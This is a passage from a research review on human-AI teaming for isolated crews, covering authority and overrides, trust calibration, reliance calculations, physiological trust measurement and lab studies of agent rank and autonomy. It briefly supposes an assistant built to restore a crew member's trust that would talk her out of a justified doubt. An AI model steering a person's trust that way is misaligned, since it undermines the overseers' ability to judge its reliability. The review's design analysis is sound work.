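In *You can't just add autonomy*, Gladman, chief engineer for naval architecture at the engineering firm Expleo UK, argues that submarine designers have to plan for autonomy from the start. He now often hears people say "We'll just add autonomy" about future boats, and he thinks this is a mistake. In a conventional submarine, the boat's systems sense what is happening, and the crew interpret the data and decide. Software that filters data, makes predictions and influences decisions changes the operator's job. This affects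 control spaces, the structure of the boat's systems and the division of tasks.

Gladman offers no test results, but the engineering point is persuasive. An override works only if the switch and cable are installed and a person has room to reach the switch. By this argument, an AI that informs and advises would suit a submarine already in service, because the crew can keep their existing jobs and ignore a bad recommendation. Letting the same AI move the planes that control the boat's depth would require changes to the control room, the drills and possibly the number of people on watch.

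He also wants clear boundaries of authority, predictable transitions and an override that nobody can misunderstand. In the coolant leak, the assistant could begin a predictable handover by reporting which valves it has closed, what it was about to do and what it can't explain. It would keep acting within its bounds until the engineer says she has control, so that control never lapses.

The assistant should wake the engineer at the first alarm, so that she doesn't take over late and unprepared, as the pilots of the iced-up aircraft did. Frizell and Weir point out that a second automatic system that tries to recover from the first one's failure could delay her further. Early calls will sometimes prove unnecessary, and a tired crew may come to resent them.

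An override also needs a duration. If the engineer reopens a valve, the assistant must not close it again five minutes later just because its original rule still applies. It should leave the valve open until she ends the override, and show the rest of the crew that she is holding it open.

Letting a human override the AI becomes harder to defend when that person is impaired. In another of Wojdecka and colleagues' scenarios, an astronaut assigned to the Mars surface loses so much sleep that he becomes acutely confused. He has kept quiet about his symptoms to protect his medical privacy, and he won't engage with the agent. The agent takes on more of the work, brings in the medical officer and alerts doctors on Earth. Wojdecka and colleagues recommend that crews help set these escalation rules during training, so that everyone knows when a conversation with the agent stops being private.

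Bringing in the medical officer keeps a person in charge, but not if the medical officer is the patient. Wojdecka and colleagues expect the agent to take more responsibility then, and Tokadlı and Dorneich require an AI to back up an incapacitated teammate and notify the other crew members and the ground. The AI would then have the most authority when the fewest people were fit to check it. Both proposals rest on expert opinion rather than trials with sick crews, so they are more useful as cases to rehearse than as proof that the rules would work.

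Tokadlı and Dorneich leave conflict between people and AI to future research. Giving a person the final say settles a disagreement, but that person may still be wrong. For the leak, the crew might agree that if the assistant suspects one section and the engineer another, they will isolate both, since that is reversible and helps in either case. If the two still disagreed after 20 minutes, the commander would decide, leaving 10 minutes to act.

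People can give the assistant conflicting orders, so it needs a rule for whose order to follow. For example, the engineer may want a cooling loop shut down while the doctor wants it kept running because it chills her medicines.

### Whom the AI answers to

Experiments on human-AI teams offer little guidance on that point. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) classified 54 experiments from 53 papers. People managed others in 20 of the experiments and AI did so in two, while AI gave advice in 32 and people in four. The experiments fell into five main types:

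| Team type | Experiments | Roles | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | One AI and one person, taking turns at different jobs | One member leads, and the person decides |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different jobs, working as a unit | Shared |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One AI and one person with different jobs, going back and forth | One member leads |
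| Paired equanimity | 4 | One AI and one person doing the same job | Shared |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members doing the same job | Shared |

No three of the other 12 experiments were similar enough to form a group. Hughes and Habli warn that a finding about one type may not apply to another. For instance, an experiment in which a person and an AI score goals together in a video game provides little evidence about an AI that recommends repairs to an engineer.

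None of the 54 experiments Hughes and Habli reviewed had an external manager, a leader outside the team such as mission control for a spacecraft crew or a command ashore for a submarine crew. They searched only for papers with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so they could have missed relevant studies of "human-autonomy teams". The gap still matters because an isolated crew's AI may have to report both to someone aboard and to someone far away, who may be unreachable when the AI needs instructions.

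Written requirements are more specific about what an AI should be able to do than about whom it should obey. Tokadlı and Dorneich's list has 36 entries, on teaming, capabilities, task allocation, interfaces and training. The first requires every team to define its roles, its authority and how it allocates functions, but leaves designers to decide what those should be. No entry gives the AI a rank or a place in the chain of command. The AI must tell people what it can and can't do, show its reasoning, and warn them when a procedure isn't resolving the problem. People and AI must also monitor each other.

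Wojdecka and colleagues cite NASA's human-system standard, NASA-STD-3001, for the practice of keeping crew interfaces consistent across systems, which reduces training and errors, but they argue that medical systems for long missions should adapt more to each astronaut. Neither approach determines who commands an AI, so a crew would also need a short written rule that names who may give the assistant orders, whose order prevails in a conflict and which orders it must refuse. Such a rule would probably be more useful than a rank, since calling the AI a "lieutenant" would confuse people if it couldn't vent coolant on its own authority.

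Four of the requirements say that training should suit each person's experience, give people and AI a common operational language, prepare them together as a team, and continue during the mission. Training also has to make up for lost apprenticeship, because a novice who flies alone with an AI no longer learns beside an expert. Pilots also told Tokadlı and Dorneich that they wanted to know how experienced their AI colleague was.

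The list draws on interviews with four pilots and two former astronauts, and on prototypes that 20 pilots and 44 other participants tried in simulators. Tokadlı and Dorneich say it still needs validation in realistic missions. The pilots were willing to hand the AI as many tasks as possible and saw themselves as supervisors, which is close to the level 3 relationship that Frizell and Weir advise against in their warship paper. The pilots still preferred a human co-pilot.

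### Thirty minutes to act, forty for an answer

Suppose the coolant leak begins when a signal takes 19 minutes to travel between the ship and Earth. Even if mission control needs only two minutes to think, which is optimistic, its answer arrives 40 minutes after the crew ask, and they have only 30 minutes. The table shows one possible division of authority for this invented fault. "Live contact" means that answers arrive within seconds, as they would soon after launch.

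| Function | Live contact | Delayed contact | Blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Assistant; mission control watches the same readings | Assistant; a crew member checks with a handheld sensor | Same as delayed contact |
| Diagnose | Mission control, using the assistant's analysis and the engineer's inspection | Assistant; the engineer inspects the pipes to check | Same as delayed contact |
| Recommend | Mission control | Engineer | Same as delayed contact |
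| Execute | Assistant closes valves; engineer vents if mission control approves | Assistant closes valves; engineer vents if the commander approves | Same as delayed contact |

When contact with mission control changes from live to delayed, the assistant still detects the coolant leak, but it also takes over the diagnosis. The engineer takes over the recommendation, and the commander takes over approval for venting. A crew member now has to provide the second check, so the engineer examines the pipes before the commander decides whether to vent irreplaceable coolant.

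The table is the same for delayed contact and blackout because, even with delayed contact, Earth's answer would arrive too late. If the same leak left the crew two hours, mission control could remain responsible for the diagnosis under delay, but not in a blackout. The rule should therefore be based on whether the time available for each fault is longer than the time an answer takes. Making the whole ship "autonomous" on a single date would hand over some decisions too early and others too late.

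Everyone who gains or loses authority has to know when the change happens. That includes mission control and all four crew members, since any of them might be the one awake. Somebody must also change the assistant's settings. If its software still requires mission control's approval before it unlocks the vent, the vent will stay locked while the engineer waits at the valve, because the approval can't arrive in time.

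Mission control could also cause trouble if it doesn't know that the commander is now in charge. It first sees the leak at minute 19 and sends a command at minute 21 to restart the pump on the damaged loop. The command arrives at minute 40, after the engineer has vented the loop, so the pump would run dry. The assistant should hold any command that relies on old readings until the commander confirms it.

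The crew report to Earth in both cases. When communication is only delayed, they can start receiving advice on how to manage with one cooling loop from minute 40. If the leak happens at the start of a long blackout, the assistant stores the record and the crew may have to manage alone for about three weeks.

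## How trust is defined, modelled and measured

An engineer may have the authority to overrule the life-support assistant but not know when she should. Checking every recommendation would take hours each week, but if she checks none, she will eventually act on a wrong one. How much she checks depends partly on how much she trusts the assistant, and trust is hard to define and measure.

### Trust and reliance

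*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed definitions of trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or a kind of behaviour. It defined trust as an attitude, in which a person feels that an agent, whether human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

They place this attitude in a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. If the engineer believes that the assistant's last eight diagnoses were right, she trusts it and intends to follow the ninth. Reliance is what she then does, which may not match her trust. She may follow a diagnosis she doubts during a coolant leak because she has no time to test it, or ignore an assistant she trusts because she can read the gauge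 faster than she can ask.

The definition also implies that trust matters only when something is at stake. A student who might lose a small bonus if a simulated agent makes a mistake is barely vulnerable, so laboratory studies mostly measure a mild form of trust.

People misuse automation when they rely on it in conditions it can't handle, and disuse it when they reject it even though it could have helped. In one of Lee and See's examples of misuse, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

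Whether people misuse or disuse a machine depends partly on how well their trust matches what it can do. Lee and See describe that match in three ways:

- Calibration is how closely the level of trust corresponds to the machine's capability. Overtrust exceeds the capability, and distrust falls short of it.
- Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If the assistant's accuracy falls from 98% to 60% and the engineer's trust barely moves, her trust has poor resolution.
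- Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. With functional specificity, she trusts the assistant's advice on air more than its advice on water if it is better at air. With temporal specificity, her trust drops when a sensor fails and returns after the repair.

A crew's trust in an assistant could be well calibrated on average and still be wrong for particular tasks. If the assistant gives excellent advice about air and poor advice about water, an engineer who trusts it moderately on both will waste time checking the air advice and accept too much of the water advice.

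### Differences between people and changes over time

A 2015 model by Hoff and Bashir uses three layers of trust to explain why two people can trust the same machine differently. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with personality and culture. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) cites a study in which Mexican citizens were more likely than US citizens to trust automated decision aids. Situational trust depends on the context. The paper gives the example of an operator overwhelmed with work, who may rely on automation more. Learned trust comes from experience with the particular system.

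A person can be trusting without being gullible. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53% of failures when the automation's reliability was constant, compared with 19% for low scorers. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, but say this needs more research. Choosing only sceptical astronauts might therefore not produce a more watchful crew.

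Experience in a job may also affect trust. In a 1996 study that Lee and See describe, pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. If astronauts resemble pilots in this respect, experiments with students will underestimate how readily a real crew would accept an AI's advice.

In research on relationships between people, disposition matters most when a situation is ambiguous and less as people get to know each other. By the eighth month of a flight to Mars, learned trust should therefore matter most. But an unfamiliar fault would make the situation ambiguous again, and the doctor and the engineer might fall back on different habits just when they need to agree.

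In *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020) try to explain how trust develops over a long relationship. Their model adds "relationship equity", a store of goodwill between two parties that grows with good interactions and shrinks with bad ones. The robot or its designers can repair trust that is too low, for example by explaining what caused an error, or dampen trust that is too high, perhaps by warning people about a weakness before it matters.

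Goodwill towards an AI assistant could help or harm an isolated crew. After six months of good advice, an engineer might forgive one wrong diagnosis. That would be sensible if a loose cable had caused the error, but if a sensor had begun to drift, her goodwill would make her slower to notice that the assistant had become less reliable. An apology or a confident explanation from the assistant could delay her further. The assistant should therefore try to repair trust only after somebody has established why the diagnosis was wrong.

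In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) review more recent research, partly because automation has become more capable, and argue that machines should respond to the people they work with. Calibrating trust in such a machine is harder, because its behaviour changes as it adapts to the crew.

### When to accept advice without checking it

A simple calculation gives the level of reliability at which a crew should stop checking. Suppose the assistant is right with probability *p*, wrong advice costs the crew *L* minutes, and a check takes *c* minutes and catches every error. Checking costs *c* every time. Accepting the advice unchecked costs nothing when it is right and *L* when it is wrong, so the average cost is (1 − *p*) × *L*. The crew should accept it unchecked when

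(1 − *p*) × *L* < *c*.

Suppose the assistant reports a failed scrubber. If it is wrong and the engineer acts without checking, she will spend three hours dismantling a working machine, so *L* is 180 minutes. Checking the diagnosis with a handheld sensor takes five minutes. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, accepting its advice unchecked wastes 0.05 × 180 = 9 minutes on average, so she should check. At 98%, it wastes 3.6 minutes, so she should accept the advice. The expected time lost is the same either way at about 97.2%.

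The rule also shows why functional specificity is useful. Suppose nine faults in ten are familiar, and the assistant correctly diagnoses 99% of those but only 89% of the unfamiliar ones. The engineer then loses an average of 19.8 minutes on each unfamiliar fault if she accepts the advice unchecked. If she checked only the unfamiliar faults, she would lose an average of about 2.1 minutes per fault, compared with 3.6 if she accepted everything, as the assistant's overall reliability of 98% seems to justify.

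Fatigue changes the answer by making checks slower. If an exhausted engineer needs 20 minutes for the check, she should accept advice that is 95% reliable, though she should check the same advice when rested. As long as tiredness is only slowing her down, this is a reasonable use of her time, although an observer might call it complacency. Designers could help her more by making the check easier than by telling her to be vigilant. If the assistant displayed the raw pressure readings beside its diagnosis and she could check them in one minute, even advice that is 98% reliable would be worth checking.

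Tired people also miss errors. If a check catches only half the errors, it saves half of the expected loss. At 95% reliability that is 4.5 minutes, so a five-minute check is no longer worthwhile.

The rule works best when the crew can measure the loss in the same units as the check. Nobody can put a value in minutes on a crew member's life or on a cooling loop that the crew cannot refill. For those decisions, the crew need to agree before launch that somebody will always check if there is time.

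### Learning from successes and failures

The calculation assumes that the crew know how reliable the assistant is, but they have to estimate this from experience. A common model treats trust as that estimate, which rises with every success and falls with every failure.

The model represents the estimate with a beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible reliability between 0 and 1 is. Before any experience, every value is equally likely (a "uniform prior"). After *s* successes and *f* failures, the average of the distribution is (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2). Nine successes and one failure therefore give 10/12, or 83.3%. Another success would raise this to 11/13 (84.6%), while another failure would lower it to 10/13 (76.9%). At this point, a failure lowers trust about five times as much as a success raises it, even when people update their estimates rationally.

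After 200 successes and no failures, the beta model's estimate is 99.5%, and one failure lowers it only to 99.0%. People may react much more strongly. Hobbs and Li describe a study of a system that takes control of a fighter jet to stop it from hitting the ground. One pilot said that a single mistake would probably make pilots turn the system off, although it has since been credited with saving 13 pilots. A pilot might reasonably turn it off because an error near the ground can be fatal, or because one error shows something about how the system works that a count leaves out. The beta model would not predict that decision.

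The model also doesn't fit everyone's reported trust. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which Chung and Yang sorted people into three types: "Bayesian decision-makers", who update roughly as the model predicts, "disbelievers", whose trust stays low, and "oscillators", whose trust swings widely. A crew of four could easily include all three types.

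Even a perfect Bayesian would find it hard to estimate a low error rate from a few uses. If the assistant makes one error in 50 uses, the chance that a crew see no error in their first 20 uses is 0.98^20, or about 67%. After 20 uses without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is still about 14%, because an assistant with that error rate would have about a 5% chance of producing such a run.

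| Uses, all without error | Estimated reliability (beta model) | 95% upper bound on error rate | Chance that an assistant with a 2% error rate gets this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95.5% | 14% | 67% |
| 50 | 98.1% | 5.8% | 36% |
| 107 | 99.1% | 2.8% | 12% |

In the scrubber example, the engineer should stop checking when the error rate is below 2.8%. To be 95% confident of that from experience alone, she would need 107 uses without an error. At one fault a week, this would take just over two years, which is most of a Mars mission. An assistant with a 2% error rate is reliable enough for her to stop checking, but it has only a 12% chance of completing 107 uses without an error.

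The crew may also miscount how often the assistant is right. For example, the assistant might wrongly attribute high carbon dioxide to a faulty filter. If the engineer replaces the filter and the carbon dioxide falls because two people have stopped exercising, she will record a success. Once she stops checking the advice, she will discover only the errors that have visible consequences. To avoid biasing her estimate, she could keep checking a random sample of the advice, including advice she would accept under the rule.

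An agency can improve the starting point by testing the assistant on thousands of simulated faults before launch. These tests would be far more informative than a uniform prior if the simulated faults resembled real ones, but less informative about faults nobody had imagined or after a software update. The crew could also hold drills in which mission control feeds false sensor readings to the assistant, but drills take time, and the crew might suspect that a real alarm was another drill.

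Lee and See describe three bases for trust in automation: performance, meaning its track record; process, meaning how it works; and purpose, meaning why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. Suppose the engineer knows that the assistant infers a clogged filter from the difference between two pressure sensors' readings. She can then predict that it will go wrong if one of the sensors fails, even if this has never happened. She might also learn, before it makes any error, that its designers never intended it to diagnose a cabin with the exercise bike in the wrong module.

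Some evidence suggests that the basis of people's trust in a system affects how they use it. Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022), in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, cite an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones. People relied on the swarm more when their trust came mainly from its reliability, and correctly rejected more bad recommendations when their trust came from its transparency. For a crew that rarely sees errors, being able to spot a bad recommendation probably matters more than general confidence in the system.

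### Questionnaires and behaviour

The standard questionnaire is the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. People rate 12 statements on a seven-point scale after using a system. Some statements express trust and others distrust, and researchers can combine them into one score or score the two sets separately. Other questionnaires measure dispositional trust before people use the system.

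People have to stop work for a few minutes to answer a questionnaire, and it produces one score for everything that has happened since the last one. Some experimenters therefore use a slider, from no trust to complete trust, that people can move during the task. Rindfuss and colleagues used both methods and report that slider ratings accounted for about 72% of the variation in questionnaire scores, which makes the slider a reasonable but imperfect substitute.

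Neither method measures calibration on its own. If the engineer sets the slider to 0.8, she does not necessarily expect the assistant to be right 80% of the time. A researcher could instead ask her how many of its next 20 diagnoses she expects to be right, and compare her answer with the results of drills. This would measure only her belief about the assistant's reliability, not her whole attitude towards it, but her decision to check a diagnosis depends on that belief.

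Researchers can also measure trust by watching what people do. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) lists several behaviours from an earlier review for the US Army, including compliance (following the automation's recommendation), delegation (handing it a task one could do oneself), intervention (overriding it) and response time after an alert. The review rated behavioural measures as the best kind for military aviation and aeromedical work. Researchers can record behaviour without interrupting anyone.

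The Army researchers then tested whether questionnaire answers match behaviour. Their 17 participants were military aviators with an average of about 2,190 flight hours, much closer to astronauts than the usual student participants. Each completed four five-minute trials on a computer simulation, in which they had to monitor systems, handle communications, track a target and manage resources at the same time. They could hand any task to the automation at any time, and it prompted them to do so when their performance dropped. The automation was about 70% reliable in two of the trials and 90% in the other two. The aviators completed a questionnaire on their general propensity to trust before the trials, and Jian's checklist after each one.

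Aviators with a higher propensity to trust also reported more trust after the trials. But neither score predicted how long they left the automation on, how often they delegated a task to it or how often they followed its prompts. The closest of these relationships, between the checklist and following prompts, had a *p*-value of 0.386. The aviators also did not use the automation significantly more when it was 90% reliable than when it was 70% reliable.

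The type of task mattered much more. Aviators delegated resource management on 59 of 68 possible occasions and tracking on 51, but communications on only 25 and system monitoring on 24. They also followed prompts more often when they reported a higher workload. They tended to leave the automation on for longer when they turned it on themselves than when they did so after a prompt. Using it improved their scores by about one point for every additional 10% of the time, but did not make the work feel easier. Ranes and colleagues suggest that this was because the aviators kept monitoring it.

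Ranes and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between belief and behaviour, and that questionnaires alone are not enough. The warning is fair, but the result doesn't prove that trust has no effect on use. With 17 people, a moderate relationship could easily go undetected. Five minutes is also very little time to distinguish 70% from 90% reliability while doing four tasks. The automation improved performance and its mistakes hurt nobody (*L* in the decision rule was small), so even a suspicious aviator had good reason to use it. The relationship might be stronger when a wrong recommendation can lead to the loss of a module.

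A study of this kind shows how a mission could misread its crew. If acceptance of the assistant's advice rose from 70% to 95% in the sixth month, mission control might see growing trust, but the cause could be exhaustion. A questionnaire would help tell the two apart, provided the crew answered it honestly. They might not if they believed their answers would affect their chances of another flight.

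### Inferring trust from the body

Researchers hope that sensors can track trust continuously without having to ask people. Rindfuss and colleagues used the widest range of sensors so far. Twelve people worked with a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. The system was right 67% of the time in some sessions and 84% in others, and it explained its confidence in either terse or natural language. Participants could accept its classification, or open the images and judge for themselves. They came in on four days, and the task paused every 45 seconds so that they could rate their trust on a slider, which produced 2,304 ratings.

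Six kinds of sensor recorded heart activity, breathing, sweat, eye movements, electrical activity in the brain (EEG) and blood oxygen in the brain (fNIRS, which shines infrared light through the scalp). The researchers added personal background and "embedded measures" taken from the task itself, such as how often people opened the images or disagreed with the system. They fitted a statistical model to five-sixths of the trials and used it to predict trust on the remaining sixth. The model scored 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, and its typical error was about 13% of the slider's length.

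That sounds promising, but the test trials came from the same 12 people on the same days as the data that built the model. Predictions got worse when the researchers tried the model on someone it had no data from. Some of its success may come from recognising who is generally trusting, since it used personality scores, age and race as well as body signals. It also did worse with people whose trust changed sharply, although sudden changes are what a mission would most want to detect. And the model kept 11 of the 16 embedded measures but only 35 of the 125 EEG features, so simple records of behaviour may provide much of the information at far less trouble. (One of the 16 was itself a question, asked after each trial, about how much people had relied on the system.)

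Poor performance on people a model was not fitted to would matter less for a space crew than for most users, because an agency knows its astronauts years in advance and could fit a model to each of them during training. Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025) took this individual approach in *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming*. Ten students supervised a robot arm in a simulation set on the International Space Station. The arm placed supplies on a rack, correctly either 90% or 30% of the time. During a session of about an hour, the students moved a trust slider whenever they liked, between 66 and 281 times each, while a cap with 62 electrodes recorded their EEG.

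The researchers compared two ways of using the EEG, measuring either the strength of the signal in each region of the brain or how closely signals from different places were synchronized, which may reflect regions working together. The second method usually predicted trust better, but the benefit varied widely, with error falling by 1 to 5% for one student and by 55 to 67% for another. The models performed worst for students who changed their ratings often and by large amounts.

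Dividing the data at random may also have made both methods look more accurate than they are. Bales and colleagues built and tested each model on moments from the same hour, so a test moment could fall close to one used to build the model. A better test for a long mission would fit the model in one month and try it in the next, because sleep loss, weightlessness and boredom could all change a person's brain signals without changing their trust. The students in this study had slept five to eight hours the night before, and the study did not test wearing the electrodes for months at a time.

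Eloy and colleagues studied teams, which are closer to the situation of a crew. In their study, 19 pairs of students each worked with a software agent to decide where in Denver to place crime-prevention resources. The researchers found it feasible to use fNIRS data from the 15 seconds before a decision to predict whether a person would trust the agent. They also found that when the agent communicated less, the two people trusted each other less and their team became less cohesive. If this also happens on a spacecraft, measuring each astronaut's trust in the AI separately will miss the AI's effect on trust between crew members.

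Calibration depends on how well a person's trust matches the assistant's reliability, and sensors still measure only the trust. Suppose they show that the engineer's trust has fallen by half after the assistant blamed the wrong filter. She may have overreacted to a single error, or she may have correctly noticed that a sensor the assistant relies on is drifting. An assistant programmed to restore her trust whenever it dropped would help in the first case but would talk her out of a justified doubt in the second.

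## Laboratory experiments on an AI's rank, role and autonomy

A crew's trust in its AI assistant ought to depend on how often the assistant is right, but it may also depend on the assistant's standing. Experimenters can test this by giving people equally accurate agents that differ in rank, in how the experimenter describes them, or in how much they do without permission. If people then trust or blame the agents differently, the difference can't be due to accuracy.

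### Rank and blame

In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, Gall and Stanton (2024) recruited 32 Australian adults through Facebook to play an air-traffic game. The results cover the 31 who completed the experiment. Players guided aircraft past an area of enemy fire to a landing strip. A software agent suggested routes, and players could accept a suggestion, reject it, ignore it or steer the aircraft themselves.

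Every player held the rank of two stars. Over 24 short trials, each player worked with six agents that wore one, two or three stars, making them subordinates, peers or superiors. Three of the agents had a human face and a recorded voice that greeted the player, while the other three looked like machines and stayed silent. All six had 10% false positives and 10% false negatives.

Players accepted the agent's suggestion in 1,688 of 8,195 recorded decisions, or about 21%. Gall and Stanton counted acceptance as trust and everything else as a lack of it. Players trusted junior human-like agents more than senior ones, the opposite of what Gall and Stanton had expected. The odds of accepting a suggestion were 1.56 times as high with a one-star agent as with a three-star agent (95% interval 1.29 to 1.88). For human-like agents in easy trials with passengers aboard, the model implies acceptance rates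 of about 41% with a one-star agent and 31% with a three-star agent. Players also accepted suggestions more readily from human-like agents than from machine-like ones.

The stars may not have worked as ranks, though. After each trial, players rated their agent from 1 (follower) to 7 (leader), and the averages for the six agents all fell between 3.75 and 3.95. Gall and Stanton suspect that players were rating the agent's performance. Some players did mention the stars when explaining whom they trusted or blamed, but a three-star agent couldn't give an order or punish anyone for ignoring it.

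The statistical analysis also overstates the strength of the result on trust. Gall and Stanton treated each decision as independent, but 31 people made about 264 decisions each, so one person who habitually refused could add hundreds of refusals. Everyone played eight trials at each rank, yet the trials with three-star agents produced 3,231 decisions and those with one-star agents only 2,235. Because steering by hand counted as distrust, participants could appear less trusting in a trial just because it was busier.

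Players also rated, from 1 to 7, how much the agent was to blame for the team's errors. Human-like agents with three stars received 0.62 points more blame than those with one star, and 0.92 more in hard trials. Among machine-like agents, rank made no significant difference. The effect of rank on blame therefore appeared only among agents whose faces also differed, since the human-like agents had different hair and eye colours while the machine-like ones were identical apart from their stars.

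Two other experiments, from 2004 and 2021, which Gall and Stanton describe, support the finding on blame. In both, people put more of the blame for a failure on a robot supervisor than on a robot peer or subordinate. They also felt more responsible themselves when the robot was not in charge. Gall and Stanton draw a similar conclusion from their own study, but they measured only the agent's share of the blame, not the player's.

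On a spacecraft, the crew might therefore find it easier to blame the AI assistant for a failed repair if it has a senior rank. That could spare the engineer an argument with her crewmates, but it could also give her less reason to ask what she should have checked.

The players scored low (an average of 2.91 out of 7) on "power distance", the belief that subordinates should obey without argument. Gall and Stanton think this may explain the players' resistance to senior agents. Submariners take orders from superiors every day and might respond differently, so the experiment would be worth repeating with them.

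### What more autonomy adds

O'Neill and colleagues, as described earlier, count a system as an autonomous agent only if it can at least carry out an action that a person has approved. Müller, Graf and colleagues (2025), in *Is it me or is it us*, tested the related idea that people feel more like a team with an agent when it has more autonomy. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plan in advance. Each of the 94 participants judged an agent at three levels of autonomy (none, partial and high). The researchers measured how strongly participants felt that they and the agent depended on each other and shared a team identity, that the agent had a unique role, and that it was a team member and not a tool.

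All four ratings were higher with partial autonomy than with none, but high autonomy did not raise them further. This result fits a curve that rises and then levels off better than the inverted U described in the paper's highlights, in which the feeling of being a team would rise and then fall. Participants' comments suggested that once an agent has some autonomy, collaboration and humanlike cues do more than further autonomy to make it seem like a team member. If so, letting the life-support assistant start a backup scrubber without approval would not make it seem more like a colleague than requiring approval would, but having it work through the fault with the engineer might.

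These are feelings about a team, and more autonomy could still change how well the team works. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, 41 people with an average age of 24 each supervised four simulated drones on four missions of five minutes. The drones photographed soldiers, and the team had to label each one as friendly, enemy or neutral and then choose a safe route for a convoy. The drones missed about 8% of the targets and mislabelled about 8% of those they found. Each participant flew one mission at each of four levels of autonomy:

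| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who labels the target | Person | Person, after seeing the drone's suggestion | Drone selects a label; person confirms or changes it | Drone; person can change it afterwards |
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61 | 61 | 54 | 53 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Wrong routes chosen, out of 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
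| Rated effectiveness, out of 5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

The improvement came between advice and consent, which sit on either side of O'Neill and colleagues' cut-off, but it is weak evidence for the cut-off because the screen also changed. With advice, a message gave the drone's recommendation and the participant chose the label from a menu, whereas with consent the menu already showed the drone's choice and the participant only had to confirm it. Saving a few clicks per target could lower workload without making the drone any more of an agent. Accuracy also rose only modestly, by about one correct target per mission.

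Participants rated their team's coordination almost the same at every level, with averages between 3.21 and 3.38 on a four-point scale. Between 10% and 20% of the answers were missing, perhaps because people didn't think they were coordinating with the drones. Participants hardly seemed to notice any change from tool to teammate at the cut-off.

Under veto, which gave the drones still more freedom, a labelled target went straight to a list of solved cases. Participants left more of the drones' mislabelled targets uncorrected than under advice or consent, and spotted fewer of the targets that the drones had missed. An assistant that closes valves first and reports afterwards could have the same effect on an engineer, especially if its reports go to a log that nobody has to open. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) also cites earlier evidence that higher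 autonomy doesn't always improve a team's performance, and suggests that varying autonomy with the situation may help.

Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the levels of autonomy. But before the analysis, the researchers had removed six people whose trust or distrust scores were far from the average. Those people are the most likely to react strongly to an agent's autonomy, so the result may not apply to a crew of four that includes someone like them.

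### Accepting a newcomer

Designers can set an agent's autonomy, but they can't directly set the impression it makes. Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Social perception in Human-AI teams*, studied two impressions that people form of one another quickly: warmth (whether someone means well) and competence (whether they can do the job). The researchers wanted to know how these impressions affect a team's response to an AI newcomer. They distinguished three responses:

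- Reflection: the team rethinks its roles and routines.
- Knowledge utilization: members recognise and use what the newcomer knows.
- Psychological acceptance: members regard it as a valuable part of the team.

In the first study, 536 US adults with university degrees thought of a team they had worked in and watched a short video of an AI that might join it. The eight candidates included IBM's Watson, two robots from the film *Interstellar*, and Rove, an AI designed to be a bad teammate, which told people that their conversation wasn't worth its computing power.

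In the second study, real teams of two or three people met on Zoom for a three-hour session and did a problem-solving task and a creative task together. A supposed AI called Vero then joined them for two more rounds. Vero was a member of the research staff speaking through an animated figure, a method known as "Wizard of Oz". The analysis covers 185 of the 225 participants, because the researchers excluded those who were inattentive or suspected that Vero was human.

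The table shows how much each response rose with one impression when the other stayed the same. In the first study, a value of 0.58 means that the response rose by 0.58 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in perceived competence.

| Response | Warmth, videos | Competence, videos | Warmth, real teams | Competence, real teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
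| Knowledge utilization | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.62 |
| Psychological acceptance | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

Competence mattered much more than warmth for using Vero's knowledge, and more for accepting it. By contrast, Harris-Watson and colleagues cite some research on human colleagues in which people prefer a "lovable fool" to a "competent jerk".

However, part of the link between competence and acceptance comes from the questionnaire. In the second study, one of the three questions on acceptance asked how confident people were in each teammate's ability to complete tasks, which is close to asking about competence again. People also gave all their ratings at the end of the session, so someone who liked Vero could have rated it highly on everything.

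Harris-Watson and colleagues varied what Vero said. Teams rated it as more competent when its script included remarks about the task (4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.50 without them). Remarks about teamwork raised its warmth rating only from 2.75 to 3.01. Crews may therefore quickly accept a life-support assistant that talks fluently about pressure and flow rates, whether or not its diagnoses are correct.

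After controlling for warmth and competence, acceptance was also the only one of the three responses that predicted whether people thought the team could keep working together. That judgment is the study's closest measure of what a Mars crew would need, but participants made it just before logging off, so the study did not test whether they could actually keep working together.

### An AI in the pilot's seat

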